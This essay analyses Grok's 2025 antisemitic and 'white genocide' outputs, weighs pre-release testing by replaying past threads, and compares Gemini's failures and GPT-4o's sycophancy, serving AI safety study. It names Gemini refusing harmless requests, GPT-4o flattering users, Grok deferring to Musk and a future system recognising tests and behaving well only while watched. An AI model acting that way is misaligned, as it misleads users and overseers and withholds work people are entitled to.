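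Musk wanted a chatbot that was less deferential to liberal opinion, but the one he got recommended the Holocaust. Medlock is probably right that Grok moved in the direction Musk intended, but wrong to treat the result as successful steering.

His reading fits the May episode better. Whoever told Grok to accept the "white genocide" claim presumably wanted Grok to repeat it. They may only have not wanted it repeated under kitten videos, and nobody can tell without the instruction's text whether it called for that too. The May episode is therefore weak evidence that Grok did something its instructors didn't want.

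### Four claims about unpredictability

People who call Grok's behavior unpredictable may mean that its developers didn't foresee it, that nobody could have foreseen it, that nobody could explain it afterward, or that it revealed the model's underlying goals. The evidence is different for each of these claims.

| Claim | May | July |
|---|---|---|
| The authors didn't foresee it | Likely for the ridicule, unclear for the off-topic replies | Well supported |
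| Nobody could have foreseen it | False, since a few trial questions would have shown it | False for the kind of failure, plausible for the details |
| Nobody could explain it afterward | Mostly false, though xAI kept the text secret | Half true, since xAI found a trigger but not why Grok reacted so strongly |
| It shows what the model wants | Unsupported | Barely supported |

xAI's own view of July is in a letter that its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, sent to members of Congress that August. Lim called the posts "a bug, plain and simple", according to Jewish Insider, and described the model as designed to stick strongly to neutrality and to skepticism of unverified authority. A company that thought of its model this way wouldn't have expected some lines about tone to make it praise Hitler. Lim had every reason to deny intent, but the shutdown supports her.

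Others could probably have foreseen the July outputs. Patrick Hall, a lecturer at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised, because companies first train these models on unfiltered text from the internet. There was also a famous precedent in Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users baited it into praising Hitler in less than a day. 80,000 Hours calls the troll pile-on of July 8 "utterly predictable". It traced the account that introduced the name MechaHitler and found posts going back years, including one that promised to keep breaking things "until we get her back", meaning Tay.

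These people described a general kind of failure, though, and mostly after it had happened. None of them had predicted which sentences in the prompt would cause it, or on what day. A developer who knows that trolls will attack still has to find out whether a particular prompt makes the attack succeed.

The explanation of the May episode lacks only a sentence that xAI presumably has but hasn't published, so the obstacle is xAI's secrecy rather than the difficulty of understanding the model. In July, xAI used ablation to identify three lines of instructions as the cause within days. Its published results don't show how much each line mattered or why this model reacted so badly to them. In Saeedy's article, Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, compared a language model to a human brain: even with a scan, "you might not really understand what's happening inside". That understanding is missing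 for July. Persona research offers a hypothesis, but nobody has published measurements of Grok.

The idea that the posts revealed Grok's true desires has the least support. The House members who wrote to Musk in July asked why people shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected patterns in the training data and weights. In one sense they did, since Grok couldn't have produced fluent neo-Nazi banter without having learned it. But early on July 8, according to 80,000 Hours, Grok praised Hitler when baited and then, with the same weights, called him a genocidal monster when asked to follow up. A settled goal should show up under many different prompts. Grok's closest known behavior to that is its deference to Musk, which appeared in Grok 4 without any known instruction and again that November.

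### How much a few sentences can explain

Hall's other explanation was that models don't precisely understand their system prompts. The old lines xAI blamed are a good example. Most people hired to run a company's account and told to match the tone of each thread would know without asking that they shouldn't praise Hitler. The lines didn't state that limit, and on July 8 Grok often behaved as though there were none.

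But Hall's explanation is too general to show why the usual limits failed on this occasion. A model also predicts the next word when it follows a prompt well, and most companies' prompts work tolerably most of the time. Grok arguably followed the line about tone too closely.

thezvi had two complaints, and they pull in slightly different directions. One was carelessness: however innocent an edit looks, "you still really should try such changes out first". The other was that the edit seemed too small to have caused all this. He was discussing the July 6 line about politically incorrect claims, and his default guess was that xAI had also fine-tuned the model.

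Lim's letter, as quoted by Jewish Insider, contradicts that guess. Lim denied that any change to the model's weights, training data or fine-tuning played a part. This is xAI's firmest denial, but it covers only "this incident" and does not rule out retraining in the weeks before.

If Lim is right, a handful of sentences did something close to what an experienced observer had considered impossible, which supports the argument from opacity. If thezvi is right, the sentences are less mysterious, but xAI had trained a model that was easy to tip into Nazism and apparently hadn't noticed, so the outcome was still unforeseen. Hall wasn't surprised, thezvi didn't believe the prompt could be enough, and xAI insisted that it was. People still disagree about this prompt after seeing the results, which suggests that they can't predict a prompt's effects from its wording.

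The evidence for carelessness is strong too. xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that is standard in the industry (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The company said it had run internal evaluations but gave no details. According to 80,000 Hours, Grok 4 came out within about a week of its final training run. xAI did publish a report in August, with some testing by outside evaluators, including the British government. Mark Riedl told 404 Media that if a hidden instruction caused the May outputs, xAI had deployed it "without sufficient testing".

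Even Yudkowsky's remarks partly support the view that the failure was avoidable. He joked that the industry trains its models on "unfiltered sewage" because filtering might cost 2% more. If that spending would have helped, the July episode is better evidence of developers' priorities than of the limits of their knowledge. Roon, a pseudonymous AI researcher whom thezvi quotes, likewise thought that prompting a model into new politics produces a "bundle of internal contradictions", but that thousands of well-chosen training examples could change its politics properly. thezvi calls this a skill issue and expects it to remain one, because doing it badly is so much easier.

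### What 300 live threads would have caught

Suppose xAI had kept 300 threads in which users tagged Grok on an ordinary day. Before releasing any change to the bot, xAI could run these threads through the complete system twice, once with the old version and once with the new. The replies are short, so one person could read all 600 in an afternoon.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) turns this idea into a method. The researchers take real past conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off before the model's reply. They have the new model write that reply and check it for misbehavior. The share of bad replies is a forecast that the developer can compare with what users encounter after release. They also found that public chat collections are a useful starting point for people without access to a company's logs. Grok's threads on X are mostly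 public, though outsiders couldn't have run them through xAI's code.

Even if only one reply in fifty had brought up South Africa in May, the chance of a 300-thread test missing the problem would have been 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. The difficulty was getting anyone to run the test. Whoever made the edit bypassed xAI's review and would presumably have bypassed a test that was part of it. xAI would have needed software that blocked untested prompts from loading. Failing that, running the same threads on the live bot every hour would have exposed the edit before most Americans were awake.

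It is less certain that testing would have caught the July behavior. If, to use invented numbers, 2% of threads are hostile and a fifth of those draw an extremist reply, then 0.4% of all threads draw one. A random sample of 300 threads would miss the problem with a probability of 0.996^300, or about 30%, while a sample of 20 hostile threads would miss it with a probability of 0.8^20, or about 1%. Testers could easily have guessed that they should include hostile threads, because users had provoked Microsoft's Tay chatbot into posting extremist messages in 2016.

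The random sample might have worked anyway, because the update changed Grok's replies in other ways besides making it praise Hitler. The update went live at 8 a.m. Polish time, and 80,000 Hours found that Polish users noticed the change that morning, hours before the Cindy Steinberg posts. The day before, Grok had answered a political question neutrally despite provocative language. After the update, it replied "Exactly" and joined in with obscene abuse of the politician Roman Giertych. Anyone comparing old and new replies to the same political threads would probably have spotted the change, even without thinking to test for Nazism.

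A quick test of this kind can miss some faults. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, screens changes to its customer service bot with batches of 100 simulated conversations. Each batch takes less than ten minutes. The screening caught changes in behavior and a fault in the software around the model, which lacked a component that reads the model's commands. The old lines in Grok's input were likewise a fault in the surrounding software. But Nubank's tests replace some of the bank's real systems with stand-ins, so they miss faults in those systems. If xAI had tested Grok with a stand-in for the upstream code, the test would not have included the old lines.

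Replaying old threads also shows only Grok's next reply, not how users would respond to it. On July 8, people saw what Grok would write and competed to get something worse. Replaying Monday's threads might have produced insults and slurs, but probably not the name MechaHitler or the posts about Will Stancil. The insults would have been enough to decide whether to release an update.

It isn't known whether xAI ran anything like this. In the letter published by the U.S. Senate, members of Congress asked whether evaluations before the May and July updates had shown any signs of antisemitism and, if so, why xAI had released the updates. Lim, answering other lawmakers, wrote that "extensive evaluations" precede every update, but that the bug had "deviated sharply" from the company's rigorous processes. Jewish Insider's account of Lim's letter mentions no test results.

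xAI couldn't predict Grok's behavior by inspecting the model, but it could have run the model and observed what it did. Pharmacologists likewise can't predict most of a drug's side effects from its chemical formula, which is one reason they run trials. The argument from opacity extends from Grok to more capable systems only if trials will fail as well. Grok's failures don't support that claim, because xAI doesn't seem to have carried out a proper trial.

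### Gemini and GPT-4o

Two failures at larger companies help show whether the problem is specific to xAI. DiResta recalls in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that in February 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini produced images of Black Founding Fathers, Asian Nazi soldiers and a female pope. Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because it has users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

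Google's system thus applied a reasonable rule with no stated limits to cases where it made no sense. One reading of Grok's behavior in May is that the same thing happened there. Raghavan doesn't specify whether the tuning changed the model's weights or added words to users' requests. Either way, half a dozen requests for historical figures would have exposed the problem, yet Google, which has far more staff than xAI, still released the feature.

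DiResta, writing just after the May episode, treats both cases as owners imposing their values on a product. She notes the irony that Musk had accused Google of doing this. She wants companies to disclose their system prompts and any manual adjustments they make in response to the news or an executive's wishes. Disclosure would help readers recognize a slant that an owner intended, but it would do less about results like the Asian Nazis, which Google hadn't intended and so couldn't have disclosed.

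The GPT-4o case is more troubling because OpenAI did test. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about how this got through:

- The standard tests, including those of behavior, generally looked good.
- A small group of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
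- Some expert testers thought that the model felt "slightly off".
- No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

OpenAI went with the users' reactions and launched the model. It later concluded that the flattery probably came from a combination of several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model for answers that got a thumbs-up, which people tend to give to answers that agree with them. Together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI edited the system prompt on Sunday night as a stopgap, then spent about 24 hours restoring the earlier model.

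Replaying 300 conversations might not have helped with GPT-4o, because the reviewers might have preferred the flattering new replies, as the users did. Flattery is harder to recognize as a failure than praise of Hitler, since it looks a lot like good service unless someone is checking for it. GPT-4o is therefore better evidence for the argument from opacity than anything that happened at xAI. The evidence is imperfect, though, because the expert testers did notice something and OpenAI overruled them.

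Google, OpenAI and xAI were all surprised by the side effects of changes they had made on purpose, so the basic problem isn't unique to xAI. But xAI stands out for the severity and repetition of its failures. Grok recommended genocide, which neither Gemini nor GPT-4o did, and xAI had three scandals over Grok's instructions in under five months, with little sign that it tested more carefully after the first two.

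### From a chatbot's manners to a machine's goals

Yudkowsky and Soares had finished their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the time of the July episode, so the book doesn't use it. *If we don't control the AI industry*, a review of two AI books in Pearls and Irritations, connects the episode to the book, presenting Musk's hours of failed prompt edits as a sign of "how little control we have over the dials".

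The book's online supplement discusses the case in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, where Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Musk's plan for a truth-seeking AI misfired because "Nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI". They mention the July 6 line about politically incorrect claims but not the lines xAI blamed, though their argument doesn't depend on which line was responsible. They also cite Musk's failure to fix Grok through the prompt. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because editing the prompt is the easiest way to change a model's politics, and his failure doesn't show that careful training would fail too.

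Their own theory also limits what they can get out of the case. They hold that the way a company trains an AI to act while it is "young" has little bearing on what it will pursue once it is far more intelligent. A polite Grok would therefore not have reassured them, so a Nazi one shouldn't alarm them much more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scandal like this had a 60% chance of happening if advanced AI will end up with goals hostile to humanity, and a 50% chance if it won't. Someone who had put the chance of hostile goals at 20% should then move to

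(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.23

or 23%. Companies in a hurry will embarrass themselves in either world.

Mechanize, an AI startup, complains more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments "aren't rooted in evidence". *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* reproduces the charge with a reply from a commenter, S.K., who gives Grok as an example of how alien these systems already are. S.K. argues that almost no ordinary human would respond to a faulty prompt by playing MechaHitler. The example seems to show the opposite, because plenty of humans on X were posting the same sort of thing for fun that day, and Grok's instructions told it to reply just like a human.

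Yudkowsky and Soares make a better argument in the supplement. They expect AI systems to seem friendly in situations that resemble their training and to go wrong, sometimes spectacularly, outside them. That matches July, when Grok seems to have behaved normally in the private app and terribly in hostile threads with unfamiliar instructions. A developer can test a chatbot on past threads because new ones will be similar, but nobody can sample the situations that a much more capable system will face once it has options no earlier system had. Such a system might also recognize a test and behave well until it ends. Grok's behavior isn't evidence that this will happen, but it does show that good behavior in one setting is a poor guarantee of good behavior in another, even when the weights are the same.

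Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, saw some good in the July posts appearing on a public platform where anyone could search for them. He thought this made Grok "in some ways the most collectively-supervised AI on the planet". Users noticed the problem within hours, and xAI published the lines it blamed within four days. thezvi also welcomed such a clear warning with so little harm, though Stancil might not agree that the harm was small.

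Public supervision of Grok has worked less well than Critch hoped. X deleted many of the posts, which makes them hard for researchers to study. The publicity also contaminated the next model's search results, as xAI acknowledged in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). In November, Grok's false claim about Auschwitz was still up after two days, despite a million views.

The public can only correct failures that it can see. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says in the 80,000 Hours documentary that people are still "playing on easy mode", because today's systems misbehave in glaring ways instead of subtly sabotaging something that people rely on. The Pentagon now runs a version of Grok on an internal platform, where X users can't see or screenshot its outputs.
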